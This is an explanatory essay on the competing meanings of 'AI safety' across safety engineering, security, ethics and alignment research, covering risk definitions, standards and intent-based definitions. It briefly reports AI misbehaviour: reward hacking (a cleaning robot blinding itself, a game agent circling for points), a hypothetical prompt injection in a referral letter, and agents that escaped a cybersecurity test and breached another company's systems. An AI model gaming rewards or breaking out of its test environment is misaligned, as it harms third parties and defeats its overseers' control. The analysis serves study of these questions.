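# What "AI safety" means: its confusion with security and ethics in industry, and the effect on research

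## The words and the research communities behind them

"AI safety" is both a research field and a quality that companies claim their AI systems have and that governments ask for. On the simplest account, the field aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Researchers have not agreed on which work that includes, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), even though policymakers listen to the field's leaders and grantmakers fund it as an area of its own. In industry, the term covers preventing injury, making a model do what its designers intended, keeping attackers out and treating people fairly. Each of these jobs has its own researchers, history and conferences, and the different groups often use the same terms differently.

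### Basic terms

The narrowest definition of *harm* comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards. It covers injury or damage to people's health, and damage to property or the environment. Writers on AI usually define harm more broadly. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, includes social disruption, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) includes damage to institutions. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond, in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, sort harms by who suffers them. A navigation app that sends drivers towards a wildfire harms individuals, hiring software that discriminates against women harms a group, and a model that spreads misinformation at scale harms society. The ISO/IEC definition would exclude the hiring example, because losing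 a job offer is not an injury in its sense.

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm. A full kettle at the edge of a table, with its cord hanging down, is a hazard before anyone touches it. The idea is harder to apply to software. *Goal misspecification* means giving an AI system an objective that only roughly matches what its developer wanted. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers of the most capable models argue that their systems are safe, treats goal misspecification as a well-established hazard, but also raises the question of whether it is always a hazard or only when the system is superintelligent and scheming against its makers.

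*Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A kettle poses little risk in the flat of a careful adult who lives alone, but much more in a nursery. ISO/IEC break the probability into three parts: how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and how likely people are to avoid or limit the harm. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) works through an example in which the hazard is a language model writing biased text that harms some groups more than others. She rates the severity as "critical", because the text could lead to physical or mental injury to several people, and the likelihood as "occasional", which means between one in a thousand and one in ten. These ratings illustrate the method and are not based on measurements of a real model.

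An *adversary* deliberately looks for a way to make a system fail. A burglar who tries every window until one opens is an adversary, but a storm that breaks a window is not, because it does not search for a weak one. The computer security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *adversary* more broadly, to include any person, group, organisation or government that carries out harmful activities or intends to.

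*Alignment* is the match between what an AI system pursues and what some person or group wants from it. A taxi driver who takes the passenger's preferred route instead of the one with the highest fare is aligned with the passenger, but may not be aligned with the taxi company. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the intentions and values an AI system is meant to match may likewise be those of developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. A claim that a model is "aligned" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose intentions or values are meant.

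A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models. It is like the theory paper of a driving test, where every candidate faces the same kind of questions and the same pass mark, but a good score does not prove that the candidate can drive.

A *system card* is the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model at release. It is useful to customers even though the developer writes it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers seven areas, including cyberattack skills, alignment and general capabilities. System cards now contain many of the industry's safety claims, but they descend from the *model card*, a format that AI ethics researchers designed to document a single model. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) dates the first proposal for model cards to 2018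 and credits Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises in the whole chain of data, model and product. The original model-card paper appeared in the proceedings of the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, according to the reference list of *Model Cards Revisited* (2025).

### Four communities

Safety engineering developed in response to accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses the aviation saying "checklists are written in blood" to make the point that organisations often adopt a precaution only after a disaster. Safety engineers work in aviation, nuclear power, cars and medical devices. They list the losses they want to prevent, such as a death or a release of radiation, and ask how the system could cause them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) quotes Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of the branch called system safety, who defines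 the discipline as the management of hazards, which means finding them, evaluating them, and then eliminating or controlling them. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the field has dealt for decades with accidents in systems partly run by software.

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) compares two of the engineers' methods. In failure modes and effects analysis, an engineer goes through the ways parts can fail and traces the consequences of each. In the newer system-theoretic process analysis, the engineer looks at software, machinery and people together and searches for dangerous states that can arise even when no part has failed. NASA's space programme, the nuclear industry and aviation have all used the newer method. The results of such work often become rules in technical standards, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles, and appear in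 papers at conferences such as SAFECOMP. Khlaaf gives the example of a rule that a self-driving car must not cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Everyone agrees that a car crash is bad, but *From Silos to Systems* (2024) warns that the same methods need adapting for AI, because people dispute which outcomes are harmful and the answer often depends on context.

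Computer security dates from the late 1960s and 1970s, when many users, not all of them trustworthy, began to share a single military or university computer. Security researchers start by assuming an adversary. They write a *threat model*, which describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and ask whether such an attacker could succeed. They traditionally protect three properties: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (nobody alters the data unnoticed) and availability (the service keeps running). Their main conferences include the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, which began in 1980, and the USENIX Security Symposium. A newer conference, Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, deals with attacks on AI models.

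AI ethics grew out of the humanities and social sciences as much as computing. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Its two best-known conferences, on fairness, accountability and transparency (now called FAccT) and on AI, ethics and society (AIES), both started in 2018. Researchers in the field ask who is harmed when an organisation uses an AI system, whose values the system serves and who has to answer for it. A typical case is policing software that sends more patrols to Black, Latino and low-income neighbourhoods, even though its code may have no bugs. An ethics researcher would examine the history behind the data and the police department's decision to buy the software, and might recommend regulation or a say for residents before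 suggesting changes to the model.

The youngest of the four communities took the name "AI safety" in the 2010s. Roytburg and Miller trace its concerns to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction, and to effective altruism, a movement that made such dangers a long-term moral priority. Researchers in this community ask whether an AI system will pursue what its makers intended, and whether it will keep doing so once it is too capable for people to check its work. They publish at large machine-learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, and on websites such as the Alignment Forum.

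In the essay *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a founding research director of the UK government's AI institute recalls that the community adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015. The director, who was part of that community, believes the name was an attempt to make worries about extinction respectable by grouping them with everyday problems, such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set much of the early technical agenda, also used the term broadly, describing its subject as harmful behaviour from poorly designed real-world systems. At about the same time, others in the community began to say "alignment" for the narrower problem of a superintelligent system with the wrong goals. The labels have since traded places. A researcher recently told the director, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and the director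 remarks that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

### One wrong dose, four questions

In a hypothetical but realistic case, a hospital gives its nurses a chatbot that runs on a general-purpose language model. A nurse asks it for the dose of a blood thinner for an elderly patient with weak kidneys. The chatbot answers with a figure five times too high, the nurse gives that dose, and the patient bleeds badly.

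A safety engineer would ask how a wrong dose could get from the screen to the patient, including whether a pharmacist checked it and whether the infusion pump could have blocked it. Perhaps the chatbot had been right so often that the hospital dropped the second check to save time. In that case, every component may have worked to its specification, and the accident came from how the hospital combined them.

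A security researcher would want to know whether somebody caused the error on purpose. An attacker might have altered the hospital's drug database, or hidden an instruction to the chatbot in a referral letter that it read along with the patient's notes (a *prompt injection*). Even if investigators find no attacker, the researcher still has work to do, because someone could cause the next wrong dose deliberately.

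The ethics researcher would focus on the patient and on who is responsible. The model may give worse advice about older people, or about patients whose language was rare in its training data. The patient may not know that software played a part in the treatment. When the family complains, the hospital can blame the vendor, the vendor can cite its contract terms, and both can blame the nurse.

An AI safety researcher would look at the model's own behaviour. The model may simply have lacked the right figure, or its training may have rewarded confident answers and so taught it to guess when its designers wanted it to admit doubt. The difference matters to this researcher because more medical data might fix the missing knowledge, whereas a habit of guessing confidently could persist in a more capable model and be harder to catch.

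Current tests address several of these questions. Anthropic's system card has separate sections on bias, prompt injection and alignment, and lists its healthcare benchmarks under capabilities. The company ran these tests before release, so the hospital, or whoever sold it the chatbot, has to answer the engineer's question about the pharmacist and the pump. Passing one test is also weak evidence of passing the others, since a chatbot can ignore every hidden instruction in a referral letter and still get the dose wrong.

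Even with all the facts, the four researchers might disagree about whether the chatbot was safe. Einarsson and colleagues list several possible meanings of "safe". An AI system might count as safe if it causes no harm, does more good than harm, or causes less harm than whatever it replaced. This chatbot fails the first standard but might pass the third if tired staff used to make the same mistake more often.

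### What depends on the word

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundary affects what researchers read, whom they work with, how they judge one another's papers and whom the public treats as an expert. These effects grow stronger once journals, university departments and funding bodies form around the boundary. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour a broad definition of AI safety, but their observation also holds under a narrow one.

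Suppose a researcher wants to study whether a hospital chatbot makes more mistakes with patients who speak little English. If a foundation's "AI safety" programme covers only dangers from advanced future systems, her proposal is out of scope, but she can compete if the programme covers harm from AI in general. A conference that classifies her paper as fairness research will send it to different reviewers than one that classifies it as safety research. A health ministry that invites "AI safety experts" to advise on hospital software may leave her out, along with engineers who understand infusion pumps.

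According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, people often treat research on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal to AI safety or outside it. Roytburg and Miller found that more than 80 percent of collaborations on papers stay within either safety or ethics. Some critics from the ethics side object that work on unlikely future catastrophes takes funding, talent and attention away from people whom AI systems already harm. Some engineers reply that calls for justice are often too vague to guide how they build a model.

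The word "safety" also affects people outside the research communities. An ISO/IEC guide advises drafters of standards to avoid "safe" and "safety" as descriptions where they add no information, because readers are likely to take them as a promise that no risk remains. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Khlaaf sees a similar danger in AI, where developers who borrow the vocabulary of safety engineering can give buyers the impression that a product has met that field's requirements. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) extends the complaint to defence, charging that AI developers have used an altered meaning of "safety" to promote systems that depart from established military standards.

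## Safety as freedom from unacceptable risk

Aircraft sometimes crash, yet engineers call air travel safe. They mean that the remaining risk is low enough for people to accept. This *risk sense of safety* owes much to William Lowrance's book *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), which grew out of a study for the US National Academy of Sciences. In *Public safety*, an editorial about the book, Davis (1976) stresses that scientists can only measure or estimate a risk. The public or its representatives then have to decide whether the thing is safe, that is, whether they accept the risk.

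### The wording in the standards

Standards bodies turned this idea into a definition. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990) defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The 1999 edition shortened this to "freedom from unacceptable risk", and the 2014 edition changed it to "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The 2014 change makes no practical difference, because that edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. The definition of harm changed more. In 1990 it covered physical injury and damage to health or property. The 1999 edition added damage to the environment, and the 2014 edition dropped "physical" before "injury".

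Standards for particular technologies build on these guides. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), usually called IEC 61508, relies on the 1999 guide and applies to equipment such as a controller that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) states that IEC 61508 and the standards derived from it, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles, share this understanding of safety. ISO 26262 defines safety as "absence of unreasonable risk".

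Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI", which adds the last six words to the 1990 definition. The most important of these is "use", because it ties safety to an AI system operating in a particular place, around particular people. Habli also offers a version that replaces "freedom from" with "protection from". This version emphasizes the safeguards, which people have to keep adjusting as conditions change.

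### Which harms count

A system can be safe in this sense and still do things that people rightly object to, such as rejecting job applicants because they are women. Fearnley and Habli write that the harms safety engineers have traditionally looked for are death, broken bones, burns, severe psychological injury, and the loss of equipment or infrastructure. More recently, engineers have also looked for pollution and the destruction of habitats. They also look at how a design can strain its operators. A crowded cockpit display, for instance, can overload a pilot and slow her reactions.

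Habli keeps physical and psychological injury at the centre of AI safety, but his position on other harms has shifted. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, said the field should consider everything from social bias to physical accidents. The 2025 version leaves open whether discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy belong to AI safety or to responsible AI more broadly. It says safety engineers should consider them either way, partly because a safety measure can itself be unjust. For example, a hospital might find that its chatbot makes more mistakes with patients who speak little English and switch it off for them. That would prevent some injuries but give those patients a poorer service than everyone else.

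### Combining likelihood and severity

Once engineers have decided which harms count, they need a way to compare them. *Risk and uncertainty* gives the usual engineering definition, in which the risk of an unwanted event is its probability multiplied by the value of the harm it causes. Adding up the results for all hazards gives the expected harm:

expected harm = Σᵢ (pᵢ × sᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that hazard *i* causes harm in a given period, and sᵢ is the severity of that harm. If the harm can happen many times in the period, the expected number of occurrences replaces the probability.

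The risk from a system depends heavily on what people use it for. In an invented example, a language model gives a million answers a year and gets one in every thousand wrong. When a company uses it only to plan trips, one error in a million leads to an injury. When a hospital uses it only to suggest drug doses, one error in a hundred leads to an injury.

| Invented figures | Trip planning | Drug dosing |
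|---|---|---|
| Answers a year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong answers a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Injuries per wrong answer | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Expected injuries a year | 0.001 | 10 |

The travel company can expect one injury in a thousand years, while the hospital can expect ten every year. If the developer made the model ten times more accurate, the hospital would still expect one injury a year, a thousand times the travel company's rate with the original model. The hospital could get the same improvement without changing the model if a pharmacist caught nine out of ten dangerous errors.

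Engineers often lack the numbers needed to use the formula. They may know that a failure is rare without knowing whether it happens once in ten thousand uses or once in a million. The harms also have no natural common unit, since nobody can say how many broken wrists are as bad as one death or one polluted river. Some people reject the formula even when the numbers are good. It implies that a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people is exactly as bad as the certain death of one person, but many would work much harder to prevent the catastrophe.

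A *risk matrix* requires less precision. Engineers put each hazard into a broad band for severity and another for likelihood, and the two bands together show how urgently they need to act. Khlaaf adapts a matrix from a US military standard, with four levels of severity and five of frequency. Her most severe level, "catastrophic", includes death and permanent total disability, while "minor" covers injuries that leave no long-term harm. One of her examples is software that looks for skin cancer in photographs but was trained on data that did not properly represent darker skin, so it may mistake a cancer for something harmless. She rates this hazard "critical" and "probable". The team would then mitigate the hazard, rate it again, and repeat until no undesirable risk remains.

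In the matrix, Khlaaf's "occasional" band is so wide that two hazards can share a cell even though one is almost a hundred times as likely as the other. The matrix also rates each hazard separately and gives no way to combine the ratings, so it would not show that a system with fifty "remote" hazards may be quite likely to hurt somebody.

### Who decides what is acceptable

Neither the formula nor the matrix determines how much risk is too much. Like Davis, the 1990 ISO/IEC guide separates evaluating a risk, which is scientific work, from judging safety, which depends partly on the society that lives with the risk. The 2014 edition defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, according to "the current values of society". Under this edition, the level also depends on cost and what is technically achievable, and should be reviewed when better technology becomes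 affordable. A risk that was tolerable in a 1970 car may therefore be intolerable in a new one.

Habli doubts that the two tasks separate neatly. He thinks even estimating a risk is partly social, because it depends on uncertain judgements about things like the quality of the training data and how people will really use the tool. He wants the people who bear the risk, or representatives they trust, to take part in the decision and to ask "acceptable to whom" and "given what else". In *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff (1994) likewise argues that nobody should judge a technology's risks apart from its benefits, or without considering the views of everyone who may be exposed.

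In the dosing example, if the hospital's old procedure injured thirty patients a year, the managers might gladly accept the new system's ten. But if nearly all ten have weak kidneys, and the old procedure rarely harmed such patients, the new system would reduce the total by moving the risk onto people who gained nothing from the change. They could reasonably refuse it.

Weighing risk against benefits also makes the definition of "safe" differ from its ordinary meaning. A dying patient may accept an experimental drug that kills one in ten people who take it, because she has no better option. The risk is acceptable to her, but few people would call the drug safe. Engineers can answer that they use "safe" as a technical term and always for a stated purpose. That is fair among engineers, but a customer who reads "safe" on a product page is unlikely to know that somebody has weighed the risk against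 benefits, or whose benefits they were.

### Why reliability is not safety

Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, has long argued that a system can be reliable without being safe, so a developer can't call a model safe just because it makes few errors. *Reliability* is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, whereas safety depends on what happens to people when the whole system operates. Suppose a hospital's dosing software follows its specification perfectly, but the specification assumes that every patient has healthy kidneys. The software will give a dangerous dose to every patient with weak kidneys while working exactly as specified. Conversely, a hospital chatbot that crashes most afternoons is unreliable, but the crashes injure nobody if the nurses then look up the dose in a printed table. Khlaaf rejects alignment as a definition of safety on similar grounds,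 since a system can cause harm by doing exactly what its designers intended.

Khlaaf adds that the usual way of measuring reliability comes from hardware, where parts fail at random. Engineers can test thousands of valves and calculate how long one lasts on average. Software does not wear out, and its failures usually come from flaws in the design. These failures, which engineers call *systematic*, recur under the same conditions until somebody changes the design.

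The IEC concedes that, in general, nobody can put a probability on systematic failures. Instead, IEC 61508 sets a target failure rate for each safety function, and a developer who has met all the standard's requirements can claim to have achieved it. The lowest rate a developer can claim for a single system that runs continuously is one dangerous failure in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody could confirm that rate by watching one machine, and the claim depends on trust in how the developer built the system.

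That trust is harder to earn with a model that learns from data. As Khlaaf points out, the model's design determines how it learns, but not what it learns. Engineers gain confidence in ordinary critical software partly through *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. Khlaaf writes that such methods do not yet apply to machine-learning models, and that equivalents are missing or still in development. A developer can therefore complete a careful process and still not know what the model will do with an unusual patient.

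### Safety in a context of use

Whether someone gets hurt also depends on more than the model. Habli calls safety a property of the whole system. For an AI system, that includes the other software and devices it connects to, the physical surroundings, the people who work with it and the conditions in which an organisation uses it. A diagnostic tool that is safe when doctors have time to question its advice may be unsafe in a hospital so short of staff that they rely on it too heavily.

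The *safety* entry in Electropedia, an online vocabulary of electrical terms, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk "to the outside" from the units under consideration. Whether a system counts as safe can therefore depend on which units are assessed. Suppose a chatbot gives a pharmacist the wrong dose for a drug. The error is a danger to the outside if the assessor considers the chatbot alone, but not if she considers the chatbot and pharmacist together and the pharmacist catches it. Both assessments can be correct, but a buyer who receives only the second may not realise that it assumes a pharmacist.

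ISO/IEC require the drafters of standards to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so suppliers cannot describe a narrow use and ignore all others. The term covers any use that the supplier did not intend but could readily have predicted, including innocent mistakes by children or older people. A supplier can easily predict that a nurse will ask a general chatbot for a dose, even if the terms of service forbid medical use. ISO/IEC also rank the ways of reducing risk: first a safer design, then guards and protective devices, and finally information for the user, which people may not follow. A line under the chatbot's answer telling the nurse to consult a doctor is information for the user, the weakest of the three.

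### General-purpose models and unknown risks

Critics of the risk sense can object that it suits lifts and reactors better than general-purpose models. An engineer knows what a lift is for, but people use a language model to write poems, check contracts and ask about chest pain. In the invented example, a developer might know that its model makes one error in a thousand answers but not know how many of the million answers concern drug doses. It should expect 0.001 injuries a year if none do, about 0.1 if one in a hundred does, and ten if all do. The error rate is the same in all three cases, so more testing of the model would not narrow the range.

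Habli accepts that this is a serious difficulty, but he partly blames developers, who he says often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose. The companies that build products on these models cannot easily make up for this. They know what the product is for, but often lack the access to the model and its training data needed to estimate how likely a harm is.

Khlaaf proposes defining the context in which a system will be used before assessing its risk. She borrows a concept from automated driving, the *operational design domain*, which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. For example, an automated car may be fit for a motorway in clear weather but not for city streets or snow. She also points to aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not vehicles in general. She therefore thinks it is a mistake to start by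 trying to evaluate a general-purpose model for every conceivable task.

Khlaaf describes an AI system's domain under five headings: the field of application, the people involved, the part of the system through which a hazard arises, legally protected characteristics such as age or race, and the assets at stake. In the hospital case, the field would be human health, and the people would include the nurse who asks and the patient who receives the dose. The assessors would look for hazards in each combination, such as training data with too few older patients, and then rate every hazard in the matrix. Using the model for triage later would require a new assessment.

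This answers much of the objection for products with a clear purpose. A hospital can decide that its chatbot will answer questions about twelve drugs and refuse all others. The proposal is weaker for a general-purpose chatbot open to the public, because its developer would have to restrict users to a domain when the product's appeal is that it has none. Defining a domain also helps assessors find hazards but not estimate how likely each one is, and Khlaaf calls estimating failure probabilities in AI an unsolved problem.

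That problem is worst for harms that have never happened. Nobody can calculate from past cases how often an AI system might escape its developer's control. An assessor could still write "catastrophic" and "improbable" in the matrix, but "improbable" would be a guess. The ISO/IEC description of "safe" doesn't help much either, because it means protection from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm, and people may not recognise a new hazard until it has hurt someone.

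One response is the *precautionary principle*, which doesn't require a probability. As *Risk and uncertainty* explains it, people need only establish that a sufficiently bad outcome may occur if they take no precautions. That gives a regulator grounds to act before the first disaster. But people can imagine a terrible outcome for almost any powerful technology, so the principle needs a further test of which ones to take seriously. Precautions can also do harm, for example if a hospital withholds a dosing tool that would have prevented more errors than it caused.

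Another response is the *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Habli recommends it because the risk is rarely certain and a written argument lets others inspect the reasoning. Its author starts with a claim, such as "this chatbot poses no unacceptable risk to patients on these wards", and breaks it into smaller claims about the model, the pharmacist and the pump. The author must support each smaller claim with evidence and state the assumptions. A reviewer can challenge a particular step, perhaps by showing that no pharmacist works at night.

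A safety case for the most capable models may not need all of the missing probabilities. A developer can argue that its model lacks a skill that a disaster would require, or that other safeguards would stop the model from causing one. Such an argument does not need a record of past disasters, but it does need tests that would have revealed the skill, and it is out of date once the model or its tools improve. Researchers still disagree about which hazards the argument should start with, including whether goal misspecification should be one of them.

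A safety case also doesn't settle who accepts the risk. In Habli's example, from his work on ethical assurance, the case must show that the benefits and remaining risks fall fairly on everyone affected, so its author must first identify those people. A hospital can do this for its wards and ask patients' representatives what they think. The developer of a chatbot with users in most countries would have to include people who have never opened it, such as a patient whose nurse consulted it without telling her.

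## Safety as reliable pursuit of the designers' intent

To estimate a risk, a developer has to know how people will use its system. Saying what it wanted the system to do should be easier, and much AI research starts from that intent. In the *intent sense of safety*, an AI system is safe if it reliably pursues what its designers intended. This sense grew out of research on accidents, which at first treated unwanted behaviour and harm together.

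### Accidents with a cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) defines accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that may emerge when developers specify the wrong objective, take too little care over how a system learns, or make other mistakes in building it. This definition excludes harmless malfunctions and injuries that the designer meant to cause. The paper sets aside privacy, security, fairness and economic effects as separate problems that also deserve work.

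"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example and sorts the robot's possible accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written the wrong objective. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will probably knock over a vase in its path, which is a *negative side effect*. A robot rewarded for an office free of messes might disable its own vision so that it finds none, which is *reward hacking*. In other cases, the designer can recognize a good result but cannot check often enough. The robot should throw away a sweet wrapper and keep a phone, but it can't ask about every object on the floor. Even with the right objective, the robot may learn badly. It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or carry habits from the office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous.

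The designer could take away reward for breaking the vase, but the room contains many other things that the robot could ruin, and she may not be able to list them all. She could instead penalise any change, in proportion to the distance *d*(*sᵢ*, *s₀*) between the room's present state and its state at the start. Amodei and colleagues point out that such a robot would also resist changes that other people make. It might put back every chair that somebody moved. She would do better to compare the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, except when the robot is carrying something heavy and doing nothing means dropping it. Amodei and colleagues conclude that the designer wanted something like "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". On that reading, her intent included avoiding harm, although she never wrote it down.

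*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) pairs three of the five problems with real deployments to look for what this scheme leaves out. The scheme traces each accident to a step in the technical design, so it misses dangerous decisions made after the design is finished, such as a hospital's decision to stop having a pharmacist check a chatbot's doses.

### From accidents to intentions

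Later definitions often mention only the designers' intent. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of introductory briefs from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes AI safety research as a search for the causes of "unintended behavior" and for tools that make it less likely. CSET wants this research because failures could cause significant harm, but its description covers any unintended behavior, whether or not it could hurt someone.

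CSET's overview of AI safety divides the field into three parts. Robustness means that a system stays within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, assurance means that its operators can analyse and understand it, and specification means that its behaviour matches the designer's intentions. CSET's brief on specification notes that designers can describe some tasks precisely, such as picking out the squares of a picture that contain a traffic light, but that many intentions are hard to express mathematically. The overview does not cover fitting a system into existing networks or training its operators. CSET calls both worthy of attention, but a safety engineer would regard them as central.

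Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2016 paper, uses a narrower idea. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said that by alignment he meant *intent alignment*, the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". An AI can be aligned in this sense and still cause harm. Jones (2024), in *What is AI alignment?*, a course text from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, gives the example of a medical system that aims for accurate advice but makes dangerous recommendations. Jones classes this as a failure of competence.

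"Trying" is an odd word for software. Jones uses it for what a system appears to be optimising, judging by how it might choose between actions, and separates three goals that can come apart:

- *X* is what people really want, such as a more valuable company.
- *X′* is the measurable substitute they train the system on, such as a higher share price.
- *X″* is the goal that the system's actions imply after training, such as more news articles about a rising share price.

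If *X′* differs from *X*, the developers specified the wrong goal, which researchers call *outer misalignment*. A system with this fault might hack the stock exchange. If *X″* differs from *X′*, the system learned something other than the goal they specified, which researchers call *inner misalignment*. For example, a program trained on mazes whose exits are all in the bottom right corner might learn to head for that corner, and get stuck there when a new maze has its exit elsewhere.

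Jones admits that researchers often disagree about which label fits a failure. They also find it hard to tell whether a language model failed because it could not do the task or because it was pursuing something else, since a different prompt sometimes produces a much better answer.

By 2025, some writers had split the two halves of the 2016 definition into separate categories. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reserves "accident" for harm that nobody foresaw and uses "misalignment" for systems that knowingly act against their developer's intent. Amodei and colleagues would have counted a robot hiding messes as an accident. Under the newer division, the classification depends on whether the robot "knows" that its designer wanted a clean floor.

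### Whose intent counts

These definitions differ on whose intent matters. Amodei et al. and CSET refer to the designer, Jones to the system's creators, and Christiano to "you". *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model launched in September 2026, claims better understanding of "user intent".

These people often want the same thing, but not always. Suppose a hospital has set up its chatbot to answer questions about twelve drugs, and a nurse asks about a thirteenth in an emergency. The nurse wants an answer, the hospital wants a refusal, and the developer may have forbidden medical use altogether. The patient, who hasn't been consulted, wants the right dose, whoever provides it. The chatbot will go against someone's intent whether it answers or refuses.

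Choosing whose intentions an AI system should follow is not enough, because that person's intentions may be bad. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six things that a system could follow. It could follow a person's literal instructions, but these can have results she didn't want, as when King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. It could follow what she meant, which Gabriel considers an improvement, though she may be misinformed or want to hurt someone. It could infer her preferences from her behaviour, but addicts choose things that harm them. It could do what she would want if she were rational and fully informed, but an informed person can still be cruel. It could serve her real interests, but stealing may be in her interest. Finally, it could do what an individual or a society believes it morally ought to do.

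Gabriel prefers the last of these, partly because moral principles can combine a person's wishes with limits on them. For example, a system might do what its user asks unless that would harm someone else. Because people hold many reasonable but conflicting moral views, he looks for fair principles they could accept despite their differences, rather than the one true morality. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) notes that alignment research has tended to focus on a single human operator, and argues that people must choose principles collectively to prevent some from imposing their views on the rest.

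If society chooses the principles, a system that follows them may have to refuse its designers, and "safe" would no longer mean that the system does what its designers intended.

### Intent and harm in four combinations

Whether an AI system does what its designers intended is logically independent of whether it causes harm. It can do what they intended and still cause harm, or fail to do it without causing any.

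| | No harm | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Intent met** | An automated car moves into the turning lane on an empty road. | The same car moves into the turning lane as designed and forces a cyclist into the kerb. |
| **Intent missed** | A program playing a boat-racing game circles for points and never finishes the race. | AI agents escape from a cybersecurity test and break into another company's systems. |

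The car is invented, but the other two cases are real. The boat is from a game called CoastRunners. Gabriel describes how its designers trained the program to maximise its score when they wanted it to finish the race. The agents belonged to OpenAI. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, they reached outside infrastructure while trying to complete their assignment, compromised external accounts and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The table lists this as harm because the agents violated another company's security. It is less clearly harm under ISO/IEC's narrower definition.

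One lucky outcome does not make a system safe in the risk sense, just as getting home unhurt does not make drunk driving safe. But even for a whole system, safety in this sense is independent of how reliably the system does what its designers intend. A car that always reaches the turning lane, but often cuts people off to do so, reliably meets its designers' intent at an unacceptable risk. A game-playing program with no connection to anything outside the game can fail to do what its designers intended every time without endangering anyone.

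The car's designers surely did not want to injure a cyclist, so arguably the car missed their intent after all. The 2016 account of the vase supports this, since it treats "don't break things" as part of what the designer wanted. On this broad reading, the only harms compatible with the designers' intent are ones they wanted or knowingly accepted, such as when a weapon hits its target or makers sell a car knowing that it will injure a few people. But the broad reading makes intent difficult to test. Perhaps nobody had thought about cyclists in that lane before the accident, so a tester had no stated intention to compare the car's behavior with. A written specification solves that problem but covers only the dangers that someone thought of.

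### Khlaaf's argument

Khlaaf argues that a developer cannot establish safety by showing that a system meets its intent. She wrote the argument in March 2023, although the paper reached the preprint server arXiv only in June 2026. It has three premises:

1. Intent is a system requirement. Engineers use *system requirement* for a statement of what a system must do to satisfy its stakeholders' intent or needs. A demand that an AI system match human values is a statement of this kind.
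2. A system can meet its requirements and still cause harm.
3. Safety concerns harm, whatever its cause. The harm may come from the intent itself or from a failure in trying to carry it out.

It follows that a system can meet its designers' intent and still be unsafe.

Khlaaf illustrates the difference with two requirements for an automated car. The system requirement is that the car must move into the appropriate lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement is that its lane changes must not make other road users brake harder than two metres per second squared. A driver who slows from 50 to 35 kilometres an hour in two seconds brakes slightly harder than that. A car can therefore satisfy the system requirement and break the safety requirement in the same manoeuvre. Engineers derive the braking limit by asking what could happen to other people when the car changes lanes as planned.

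The premise that systems can harm people while meeting their requirements is hard to deny. Equating intent with a requirement is more doubtful, because requirements are stated and alignment researchers worry about intentions that nobody managed to state. Designers can also add the braking limit to the requirements, and a car that meets them all will then stay within it. Khlaaf answers that complex systems cause unexpected harm even when they meet well-intentioned specifications, so developers need a risk assessment and extra oversight however good their intentions are. This answer is convincing because the designers could add the braking limit only after somebody had worked out that lane changes endanger other road users.

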